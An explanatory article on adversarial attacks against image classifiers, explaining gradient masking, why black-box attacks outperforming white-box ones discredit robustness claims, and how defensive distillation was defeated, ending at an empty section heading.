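# Black-Box Attacks That Beat White-Box Attacks as a Sign of Gradient Masking

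## White-box attacks, black-box attacks and masked gradients

An image classifier that labels ordinary pictures correctly can still fail on copies with changes too small for a person to see. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which they judge mainly by attacking them. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole defended classifier, including its weights, and uses its gradients to work out which way to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients, and has to find the changes by using another model or by sending images to the defended classifier and observing its outputs.

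A white-box attacker knows more about the model than a black-box attacker and should lower its accuracy more, but published evaluations sometimes show the opposite. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defense called thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy against a white-box attack but 67% against images crafted on a different model. The usual explanation is gradient masking, in which the classifier is easy to fool but its gradients do not help the attacker find images that fool it.

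### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Athalye and colleagues call x′ an adversarial example for a picture x when x′ is close to x under some distance measure and the classifier gives x′ a label other than the true one. Most work on the subject measures distance with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may then alter every pixel value, but none by more than the perturbation budget ε.

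CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. A common budget for it is 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or 8 brightness levels out of 256. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the same budget as 8 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all pure black or pure white, they allow 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale.

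Changes this small matter because there are so many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear model, which multiplies the input by a weight vector w. Adding a perturbation η moves the output by w·η. If every element of η has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, the output moves by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The largest single change stays at ε however big the image is, but the total effect grows with n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ε of 0.031 moves the output by about 95 times the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

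### FGSM and PGD

Both of the standard gradient attacks work on the loss L(θ, x, y), the quantity that training pushes down. It is small when a model with weights θ confidently gives the image x its true label y. The attacker holds θ fixed and looks for the allowed perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, solves a simplified version. Near x, treat the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels. Each pixel then contributes its own slope times its own change, and the best choice is to spend the full budget on every pixel in whichever direction raises the loss:

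$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list with one slope for each pixel value. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. The sign function maps positive slopes to +1, negative slopes to −1 and zero to 0, so FGSM doesn't change any pixel value whose slope is exactly zero.

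FGSM's linear assumption is exact for logistic regression, so the method finds the worst perturbation within the budget. For a deep network the assumption is an approximation, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that FGSM was designed for speed rather than optimality. It was still strong enough for undefended models. Goodfellow and colleagues used it at ε = 0.25 to make one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed digits.

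Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, which lets it follow a loss surface that bends:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The image after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the step size. The projection Π enforces the budget by moving any pixel value more than ε from its original back to the nearest allowed value. Mądry and colleagues start the search from a random point inside the budget. Their strongest attack on CIFAR-10 takes 20 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8.

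### Scoring an attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, score an attack by the model's error rate on the perturbed images:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left(\arg\max h(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}) \neq y_i\right)$$

In this formula, m is the number of test images, h(x) is the model's list of class scores and y is the true label. The count includes images that the model misclassified before the attack. Other authors exclude these, which can change the result a good deal. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classifies 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so its error rate under attack is 54.2%. But if the images it originally misclassified stayed misclassified, the attack flipped only about 47.5% of those it had classified correctly. Either figure can be called an attack success rate, so anyone comparing two attacks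 has to check that the same rule applies to both.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, 45.8% in this example. Evaluators want to know the share for which no allowed perturbation works. An attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations and can miss ones that work, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A stronger attack can lower this bound. The MNIST network from the same work scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts.

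To check whether PGD was missing something, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions. This is decent evidence for the networks they studied, but weak evidence about a model whose gradients are misleading, because every restart may fail for the same reason.

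### What the attacker can see

Authors have used "white-box" and "black-box" loosely, with "grey-box" and "no-box" in between. Athalye and colleagues list what a defender might reveal or hide instead of defining the terms again. The list covers the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and training data, any randomness in the defense at test time, and whether the attacker may submit queries. Their white-box attacker knows everything except the particular random draws, though it knows the distribution they come from.

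The most precise definitions are in an appendix by Tramèr and colleagues. Their white-box adversary has the training procedure, the architecture, the training data, the random numbers used in training and the final weights. A *non-interactive* black-box adversary has only the training procedure and the architecture, and can draw fresh samples from the same kind of data. It trains a local model, called the surrogate here, runs a gradient attack on it, and submits the resulting images without first querying the defended model. An *interactive* black-box adversary can also query the defended model, choosing each image based on earlier answers.

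In the formal definition, the model returns only the top label for each query. Tramèr and colleagues note that if it also returns its class scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences, moving each pixel value slightly up and then down and recording the change in the loss. Done naively, this takes two queries per value, or 6,144 queries for one gradient on a CIFAR-10 image.

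| Access to the defended model | What the attacker obtains from it | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Weights, and therefore gradients | Gradient attack, such as FGSM or PGD |
| None | Nothing; a surrogate supplies the perturbations | Transfer attack |
| Scores | A score for every class, for any image sent | Score-based query attack |
| Top label | The name of the winning class only | Label-only query attack |

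These definitions already give the black-box attacker a lot of knowledge. An attacker who knows the training procedure knows what the defense is and can train a surrogate with the same defense. In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues go slightly further and let the attacker use the defended model's training data.

Some attacks have features of two rows of the table. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They could only send the classifier images and read the labels it returned. They used those labels to train a surrogate, then ran FGSM on it. MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of the resulting images wrong. The attack used queries to build the surrogate, but it counts as a transfer attack because the perturbations came from the surrogate's gradients.

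### Why perturbations transfer

An image crafted to fool one network often fools another with different weights. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the perturbation. They argue that adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space, so a perturbation only needs to be large enough and point roughly the same way as the gradient of the model's loss. Models trained on the same task learn similar functions, so their gradients point in similar directions and the same perturbation often works on both.

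Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by crafting adversarial examples on a deep network and running them through a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they assigned the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, which would be surprising if each model's errors were specific to that model. A quite different model, built from radial basis functions, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that shared linear behavior does not explain every error that transfers.

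Papernot and colleagues later compared the signs of each of their surrogates' loss gradients with those of the model under attack, pixel by pixel over the MNIST test images. They computed a statistic that is large when two sets of signs are correlated. It was at least 61,403 for every surrogate, compared with 596 for a pair of random sign patterns. The signs agreed most at the center of the image, where the digits are. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it produces similar perturbations for models whose signs are correlated.

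### Masked and obfuscated gradients

Papernot and colleagues gave the name *gradient masking* to defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest neighbor classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. Its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the borders between classes, so FGSM has no slope to follow. But adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by crafting perturbations on a smoothed version of the same classifier.

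*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a survey from later in 2016 by Papernot, McDaniel, Sinha and Wellman, cites that work for the term and ties the term to one mechanism, training that shrinks the gradients around the training images. The survey illustrates this with a curve that is flat around a training point and drops steeply some distance away. An attacker on the flat part cannot tell which way the drop lies. An undefended surrogate slopes at the same point, and an attacker who follows that slope reaches the drop in both models. Later authors differ on which of the two works they credit for the term.

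The wider sense has proved more useful. A masked gradient may be zero, undefined, random, or large but pointing the wrong way. In each case, the gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that nevertheless exist. The condition that they exist is essential, because a failed gradient attack looks the same on a truly robust model, which has no adversarial examples to find.

Gradient masking can be unintentional. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) warns that a defense may come to rely on masking despite its designers' best efforts, and treats masking as something that can be measured by degree. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two kinds of network trained on voting data, and traces them to the limited precision of floating-point numbers. The networks were often so confident that they gave one class a probability of exactly 1. With the usual cross-entropy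 loss, the slope at the output is the predicted probability minus the correct one, so if rounding makes the two equal, the whole gradient vanishes. A modified loss function avoided the problem, which suggests that masking can depend on the attack as well as the model.

Athalye and colleagues introduced the narrower term *obfuscated gradients* for defenses whose design necessarily causes masking, whether or not the designer intended it. They exclude networks that learn misleading gradients during training, and they identify three types of obfuscation. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defense is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats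 of Differential Privacy* (2021) also treats obfuscation as a special case of masking.

Attacking the same model on the same images with the same budget, once with its gradients and once without, exposes many cases of gradient masking. A *reversal*, in which the attack without gradients succeeds more often, is a reason to suspect masking.

White-box attacks beat black-box attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, as they normally do. Seven-step PGD on the network's own gradients reduced its accuracy from 87.3% on clean images to 50.0%. Images crafted with the same attack on a separately trained copy with the same defense reduced it to 64.2%, and images crafted on an undefended copy reduced it only to 86.0%. Athalye and colleagues examined this defense and eight others, and concluded that this one does not obfuscate its gradients.

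## Why a successful black-box attack discredits the white-box result

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report a black-box attack that lowered accuracy far more than a white-box one. They attacked a classifier that converts each image into 50,000 random waves and applies a linear model to them. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes, the classifier got 89.43% of the unperturbed test images right. PGD, the white-box attack, lowered this only to 84.62% with a budget of 8/255, which alone would suggest that the model is very robust. SPSA, the black-box attack, estimates slopes from the model's scores. It lowered accuracy to 30.12% with the same budget.

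Both figures are upper bounds on the same quantity, so the lower one replaces the higher one.

### The subset argument

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Someone who has the weights can ignore them and train a surrogate, or run the model and use only its outputs.

Let acc(a) be the accuracy that the model keeps under attack a, and let A* be its true robust accuracy. Let W be the set of attacks open to the white-box attacker and B the smaller set open to the black-box attacker. Then

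$$A^* \;\le\; \min_{a \in W} \mathrm{acc}(a) \;\le\; \min_{b \in B} \mathrm{acc}(b)$$

The first inequality holds because any attack gives only an upper bound. The second holds because W contains B, and the minimum over a larger set can't be higher.

If a black-box attack b yields lower accuracy than a gradient attack g, then A* ≤ acc(b) < acc(g). The attack g is not the best white-box attack, since a white-box attacker could have run b. The accuracy reported under g is too high by at least acc(g) − acc(b), which is 54.5 percentage points for the classifier of Yadav and colleagues.

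This conclusion doesn't depend on who is likely to attack the model in practice. A robust accuracy of 84.62% means that no change within the budget fools the model on that share of the images. SPSA found changes within the budget that fool the model on at least 64% of the images that had survived PGD. Each of these images is a counterexample however the attacker found it, and anyone can check it by measuring the change and running the classifier.

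### What a reversal proves

The inequality compares the best attack of each kind, so a particular gradient attack can still lose to a particular black-box attack for ordinary reasons. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that no attack is strongest on every model, because each makes assumptions about the model.

One-step attacks are the clearest case. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used SPSA to reduce the accuracy of an undefended network for ImageNet, a large set of photographs, from 75% to 0% with a budget of 2 brightness levels. A one-step gradient attack by Tramèr and colleagues had a budget of 16 levels and still left a different undefended ImageNet network with about 30% accuracy. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but neither had a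 defense that could mask its gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats any gradient attack that loses to SPSA, including FGSM, as a sign of masking. The subset argument doesn't support a conclusion that strong for a one-step attack.

A reversal proves that the gradient attack, as the evaluator ran it, was inadequate for this model. Masking is the leading explanation, and Carlini and colleagues call better results from gradient-free attacks strong evidence of it. They also warn that attacks very often fail because of correctable errors in how they are applied, and a bug or a badly chosen step size can produce a reversal too. The robustness claim fails either way, but the evaluator still has to find out whether the fault lies in the model's gradients or in the attack code.

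Two papers from 2026 treat the failure of black-box attacks to beat white-box ones as evidence against gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a query attack called Square did worse than three gradient attacks, and takes this as consistent with usable gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which tests an object detector, calls transfer attacks that outperform white-box ones the primary signature of obfuscated gradients, and reports that its own transfer attacks had almost no effect. Such a failure is weaker evidence against masking than a black-box success is for it, because a transfer attack that barely works on a model can't beat a white-box attack, whether or not the model masks its gradients.

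The size of a reversal is also a poor guide to how vulnerable the model is, so a small one should not be reassuring. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, had 80% accuracy under the white-box attack and 67% under the black-box attack, a reversal of 13 points. Athalye and colleagues then repaired the gradient attack by substituting a smooth function for the encoding when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. The original figure was at least 50 points too high, nearly four times the reversal, whose size depended on how well images from one particular surrogate transferred.

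### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues give a name to the quantity that a reversal partly reveals. Let ℓ be a loss, m_θ a model with weights θ, and N_ε(x) the set of images within the budget around x. The true adversarial risk is the average loss when the attacker always finds the worst allowed image:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in N_\varepsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\right]$$

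Nobody can compute that maximum for a large network, so evaluators run some attack f and average the loss on the images it returns:

$$\hat{R}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\big(m_\theta(f(\theta, x, y)), y\big)\right]$$

The model's *obscurity* to the attack f is the difference:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = R(\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta, f)$$

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, obscurity is the robust accuracy measured under f minus the true robust accuracy. It is never negative and, unlike sampling error, doesn't shrink as the test set grows. Running the same weak attack on ten times as many images gives a more precise estimate of accuracy under that attack, but that accuracy still overstates the true robust accuracy.

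Obscurity contains R(θ), so evaluators can't compute it either, but any other attack b gives a lower bound. The risk measured under b can't exceed the true risk, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) \;\ge\; \hat{R}(\theta, b) - \hat{R}(\theta, f)$$

When f is a gradient attack and b is a black-box attack that does better, the right-hand side is the margin by which b outperforms f. A stronger b raises the bound, as the repaired attack on thermometer encoding did.

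Obscurity is relative to a particular attack, which need not use gradients. Before classifying an image, the PixelDefend defense moves it towards one that a generative model assigns a higher probability. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack from PixelDefend's original evaluation, which transferred FGSM images from the undefended network. SPSA reduced this to 10%, so PixelDefend's obscurity to the transfer attack was at least 65 points. They tested only 100 images with SPSA because each query is slow. A second defense, the high-level guided denoiser, kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet against adversarial images transferred from the undefended network, but 0% against PGD on the complete defended model. The denoiser's gradients were therefore usable, and its 75% accuracy reflected the transfer attack's failure to find adversarial examples.

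The same authors found very little obscurity in a network they trained on PGD images, following Mądry and colleagues. It kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, which is the normal order. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only two out of 1,000 images. An attacker who ran both would therefore gain 0.2 points over PGD alone, which is the lower bound on this network's obscurity to PGD. They call this result "far from conclusive", since SPSA could have missed the same images as PGD.

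### How a gradient can mislead

A gradient gives the slope of the loss at the original image, but the perturbation budget lets the attacker move some distance away. Gradient attacks work when that slope predicts the loss farther out reasonably well, which it doesn't always do.

Take an image with a single pixel, two classes and a budget of 0.1. With the cross-entropy loss, the classifier is wrong once the loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose the loss follows straight lines between these points, where δ is the change to the pixel:

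| δ | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

The original image is in a narrow dip in the loss, just left of the lowest point. To the right of that point, the loss rises to a high plateau, and every δ above about 0.027 fools the classifier.

The slope at δ = 0 is −20, so FGSM moves left by the full budget. It ends at δ = −0.10, where the loss is 0.20 and the classifier is still right. PGD with steps of 0.006 moves to −0.006 and then to −0.012, where the slope is positive. The next step goes back to −0.006, and the attack alternates between these two points for as long as it runs, with a loss that never exceeds 0.30.

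Now suppose the plateau did not exist, and the loss stayed at 0.35 for every δ above 0.01. The model would be robust on this image, but FGSM and PGD would take the same steps and reach the same losses, so their results can't distinguish this model from the one with the plateau.

A transfer attack can find the adversarial example. Suppose a surrogate has no dip, and its loss rises to the right with a slope of 15. FGSM on the surrogate gives δ = +0.10, where the defended model's loss is 1.35 and its label is wrong. The surrogate's slope has the wrong size, but FGSM uses only its sign. If the surrogate's loss had sloped the other way, the transfer attack would have failed as well.

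A query attack can also find the plateau if it measures the loss far enough from the image. It evaluates the model at δ = +h and δ = −h and divides the difference in loss by 2h. With h = 0.02, the two losses are 0.55 and about 0.29, so the estimated slope is +6.5, and a full step in that direction fools the classifier. With h = 0.0005, the losses are 0.09 and 0.11, so the estimate is −20, the same misleading value as the gradient. The sign changes at h = 0.005, so the queries have to be farther than that from the image, past part of the dip. Uesato and colleagues point out that SPSA generally measures the effect of finite changes, while a gradient describes an infinitesimally small region.

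For this image, the obscurity to FGSM is 1.35 − 0.20 = 1.15 when measured in loss. It is 1 when measured in accuracy, because the model classifies the image correctly under FGSM even though an adversarial example exists.

### Gradients that point the wrong way

Tramèr and colleagues found sharp curvature of this kind in an ImageNet network trained on one-step perturbations. The surface was not flat, as the average size of its gradient was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary network of the same design. But the gradient was a poor guide to the loss further away. Taking one random step and then one gradient step fooled the network more often than taking two gradient steps. The researchers concluded that the local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

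A random start would often let PGD succeed in the one-pixel example too, because the slope leads up to the plateau from anywhere right of the dip's bottom. Restarts help less when the surface is rough everywhere, which may be what happened in the random-wave classifier. A wave with height a and frequency ω changes the loss by at most 2a, but its slope can reach aω. Suppose a wave of height 0.01 and frequency 2,000 is added to a loss that rises steadily with a slope of 5. The wave changes the loss by at most 0.02, but its slope can reach 20, so the combined slope has the wrong sign at about 42% of points. Querying the loss 0.01 to either side of any point always gives the right sign, because the trend contributes a difference of 0.1 between the two queries and the wave at most 0.02.

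Yadav and colleagues attribute their reversal to high frequencies. Their classifier approximates a Laplacian kernel, a measure of how similar two images are, using frequencies drawn from a distribution in which very large values are fairly common. Two of their other results fit this explanation. A version that approximates a Gaussian kernel uses fewer extreme frequencies, and on a set of clothing images it showed the normal order, with 42.91% accuracy under PGD and 49.19% under SPSA at the same budget. A support vector machine that used the Laplacian kernel directly, without random waves, also showed the normal order on KMNIST, with 82.89% accuracy under PGD and 88.32% under SPSA.

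### Gradients that are zero, undefined or random

FGSM and the usual form of PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient alone doesn't stop them. They fail when rounding makes the gradient exactly zero, or when it is so small that numerical error determines the sign. A less confident surrogate still has a usable gradient at the same image. A query attack helps only if the outputs change between queries. If the model returns a score of exactly 1 at both queried points, the estimated gradient is also zero, and the attacker needs a larger step h or scores from before the final rounding.

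Some defenses contain a step with no useful derivative. A ten-level thermometer encoding turns pixel values of 0.66 and 0.69 into the same six ones followed by four zeros, and turns 0.71 into seven ones and three zeros. The slope is therefore zero between thresholds and undefined at them, even though the encoding changes a good deal over the allowed range. A surrogate that takes ordinary pixels has a slope everywhere. A finite change can also cross the thresholds. They are 0.1 apart here, so a shift of 0.031 crosses one for about three pixel values in ten, and SPSA shifts every pixel at once. JPEG compression causes the same difficulty because it rounds image data. Uesato and colleagues measured 15% accuracy for a JPEG defense on ImageNet under a transfer attack and 0% under SPSA.

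In a randomized defense, the dip of the one-pixel example moves every time the model runs. A surrogate without the randomness gives the same gradient each time, and its perturbation has a fair chance of working across many draws. (A white-box attacker can also average the defended model's gradients over many draws.)

Query attacks work less well here. If each measured loss carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the estimated slope is about 0.07/h. With h = 0.02 that is 3.5, more than half the example's slope of 6.5, and averaging 100 pairs of queries reduces it to 0.35. With h = 0.001 the noise is about 70, and the attacker would need 40,000 pairs to get the same precision. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that the models that defeated the query attacks of the time were most commonly randomized, so a transfer attack may be more likely than a query attack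 to produce a reversal against such a defense.

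## Distilled networks exposed by perturbations from undistilled ones

Defensive distillation is a training method that leaves many of a network's gradients too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, and it cut the success rate of a gradient attack on an MNIST network from 95.89% to 0.45%. Two groups then fooled distilled networks with images crafted on undistilled ones. The first group included four of the defense's five designers. The second also repaired the gradient attack, mainly by rescaling the inputs to the network's last layer.

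### Training at one temperature and running at another

A network of this kind computes a number for each class, called a logit, and then uses the softmax function to turn the logits z into probabilities p. Softmax can include a temperature T:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Ordinary networks use T = 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more equal. Distillation began as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. The defensive version keeps the network the same size and has four steps:

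1. Train a network on the usual labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as T = 100.
2. Run this network on its training images at the same temperature and record the probabilities, which are called soft labels. For a badly written 7, they might be 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network as the classifier, with T set back to 1.

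Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to stop the network from fitting individual training images too closely, and the high temperature to make its outputs less sensitive to each pixel. They argued that the weights would preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to T = 1, but said the argument needed more formal analysis.

The attack used to test defensive distillation makes large changes to a few pixels rather than small changes to all of them. It ranks pixels by their effect on the network's outputs, then changes up to 112 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. On MNIST, its success rate was 24.67% at a distillation temperature of T = 5, 1.34% at T = 20 and 0.45% at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 87.89% without distillation to 5.11% at T = 100. Distillation changed accuracy on clean images by less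 than 1.4 percentage points.

FGSM did no better. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation at temperature T = 100 reduced its success rate on MNIST, at ε = 0.3, from 88.03% to less than 1.5%. The original defensive distillation paper had also argued that an attacker who knew about the defense would have no clear way to exploit it.

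### Why the gradients vanish

With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient that FGSM follows is

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The gradient vanishes when rounding makes every pᵢ equal to its yᵢ, as in the networks trained on voting data.

Suppose a network has two classes, and the true class's logit is 500 higher than the other. At T = 100, the gap shrinks to 5, so the other class gets a probability of about 0.007 and the gradient is small but usable. At T = 1, the other class gets about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to 0 and the true class's probability to 1. The gradient is then exactly zero, and FGSM returns the original image.

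Logits become this large because the softmax divides them by the training temperature of 100, so the network has to make them about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The sum of the absolute values of an image's ten logits averaged 5.8 for an undistilled MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

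A gap well below 500 is enough, since the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic at any gap above about 104. At T = 100, a gap of 104 means that the network gives the true class a probability of only about 74%. Some software rounds the gradient to zero at even smaller gaps. In an undefended network, *Busting the Paper Ballot* traced one zero gradient to a logit gap of about 98, while a similar-looking image with a gap of about 37 had a nonzero gradient.

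The original evaluation showed signs of this problem. At T = 100, the average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues concluded that distillation had made the model smoother. But they used 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ at full precision, so gradients this small are better evidence of rounding than of a flat loss surface.

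Setting T back to 1 also doesn't change the labels. Dividing every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the deployed network misclassifies exactly the same images as it would at T = 100, where its gradients are usable. The last step of distillation therefore can't remove any adversarial examples, and any robustness the method adds has to come from the training.

### A surrogate trained on the distilled network's labels

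For their attack on MetaMind's digit classifier, Papernot and colleagues assumed the attacker had no large training set, so the attacker had to make most of the surrogate's training images.

The attacker starts with a small set S₀, such as ten images of each digit, and picks a network design suited to the task. (The exact number and size of layers turned out to matter fairly little.) Each round then has three stages. The attacker sends every image in the current set to the target and records its label, trains the surrogate from scratch on these labels, and uses the trained surrogate to make new images:

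$$S_{\rho+1} = \{\,x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\,\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here ρ is the round number and Õ(x) is the target's label for x. The term J_F(x)[Õ(x)] gives how fast the surrogate F's score for that label changes with each pixel, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The formula keeps every old image and adds a copy of each, shifted in a direction to which the surrogate is sensitive. Labels for these copies help the surrogate learn where the target's label changes. Surrogates trained on random noise failed to learn the task.

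The surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and expanded them to 6,400 images over six rounds. The resulting surrogate classified only 67.00% of MNIST test images correctly, but FGSM on this surrogate still made MetaMind's hosted classifier misclassify 78.72% of the perturbed images.

The set doubles every round, so ten rounds from 100 images would take 102,400 queries. From the fourth round on, the attacker can instead extend only 400 randomly chosen images per round, which reduces the total to 3,600. Periodically switching the sign of λ raised a surrogate's agreement with its target after nine rounds from 78.01% to 89.28% of test images.

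The hosted services didn't offer distillation, so Papernot and colleagues distilled their own MNIST networks at T = 5, 10 and 100. They attacked each one with FGSM over a range of budgets, first using the distilled network's own gradients and then using a surrogate's. The direct attack failed, but the attack through the surrogate succeeded at every temperature. (They made the same comparison for networks trained on FGSM images, with mixed results.)

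Both attacks took one FGSM step and differed only in the source of the gradient. The same step worked on undistilled networks, so the weakness of one-step attacks can't explain this reversal. The surrogate was trained with an ordinary softmax on the target's labels, which are the same at every temperature, so it could copy the distilled network's decisions without copying its very large logits. The researchers also attributed the result to the surrogate's intact gradients.

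### High-confidence examples

Carlini and Wagner's transfer attack, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, needs no queries to the distilled network. They crafted images on a standard network and controlled how strongly that network misclassified them. For a chosen wrong class t, the attack looks for an image x′ that minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

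The first term keeps x′ close to the original image, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term falls as the logit of class t rises relative to the highest other logit, and stops falling once class t leads by κ, called the *confidence*. With κ = 0, the term reaches its minimum when the two logits are equal, while κ = 40 requires class t to lead by 40.

An image that barely crosses one network's boundary may fall just short of another's, so a larger lead should help it transfer. Carlini and Wagner first tested this with two standard MNIST networks, each trained on half the training data. The share of images that transferred rose steadily from κ = 0 and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When they replaced the second network with one distilled at T = 100, transfer again reached 100%, but only at κ = 40.

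The higher κ suggests that distillation made transfer somewhat harder. It also makes the result less useful as a measure of robust accuracy, because the attack has no fixed budget and raising κ can only increase the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Transfer of 100% at κ = 40 shows that distillation doesn't block transferred images, but not how accurate the network is at any particular ε.

### The repaired direct attack

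Carlini and Wagner also worked out why the few-pixel attack from the original evaluation failed. Its two versions fail for different reasons. One uses the gradients of the probabilities, which vanish because of rounding. The other uses the gradients of the logits, which don't vanish, but it treats changes in all logits as equally important. It may reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 because the pixel also raises another class's logit by 15, even though that class's probability stays near zero. Distillation makes this problem worse by making all the logits larger.

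Their main repair was to divide the logits by T before the softmax when computing gradients:

$$\hat{F}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

They used the gradients of these rescaled probabilities and changed the attack to pick one pixel at a time instead of a pair. At T = 100, the repaired attack made the network output the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It also worked at the other temperatures they tried, from 1 to 100. On an undistilled network, it succeeded on 86% of images and had to change more pixels, though they note that this comparison is unfair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

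A different attack avoids the softmax by using the objective with κ, which works directly on differences between logits. These differences don't round to zero. With κ = 0, the attack found adversarial examples for every image tested on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports almost no correlation (−0.05) between distillation temperature and average perturbation size on MNIST.

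Distillation did make these perturbations larger. For randomly chosen target classes, their average Euclidean length rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, but a perturbation of length 0.60 is equivalent to changing every value in an image by less than three brightness levels out of 256.

Rounding accounts for the zero gradients, but it can't be the only reason FGSM fails on distilled networks. The same paper notes that FGSM still fails after the logits are divided by T, and that Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

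Rescaling has since proved useful outside distillation. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) divided the logits of one CIFAR-10 network by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which does not change any predicted label. The share of zeros in the gradient and the accuracy under PGD both changed with the divisor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) used a scaling factor of 10 to strengthen the gradients of a defense that gives some training images more weight than others.

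### Later versions of distillation

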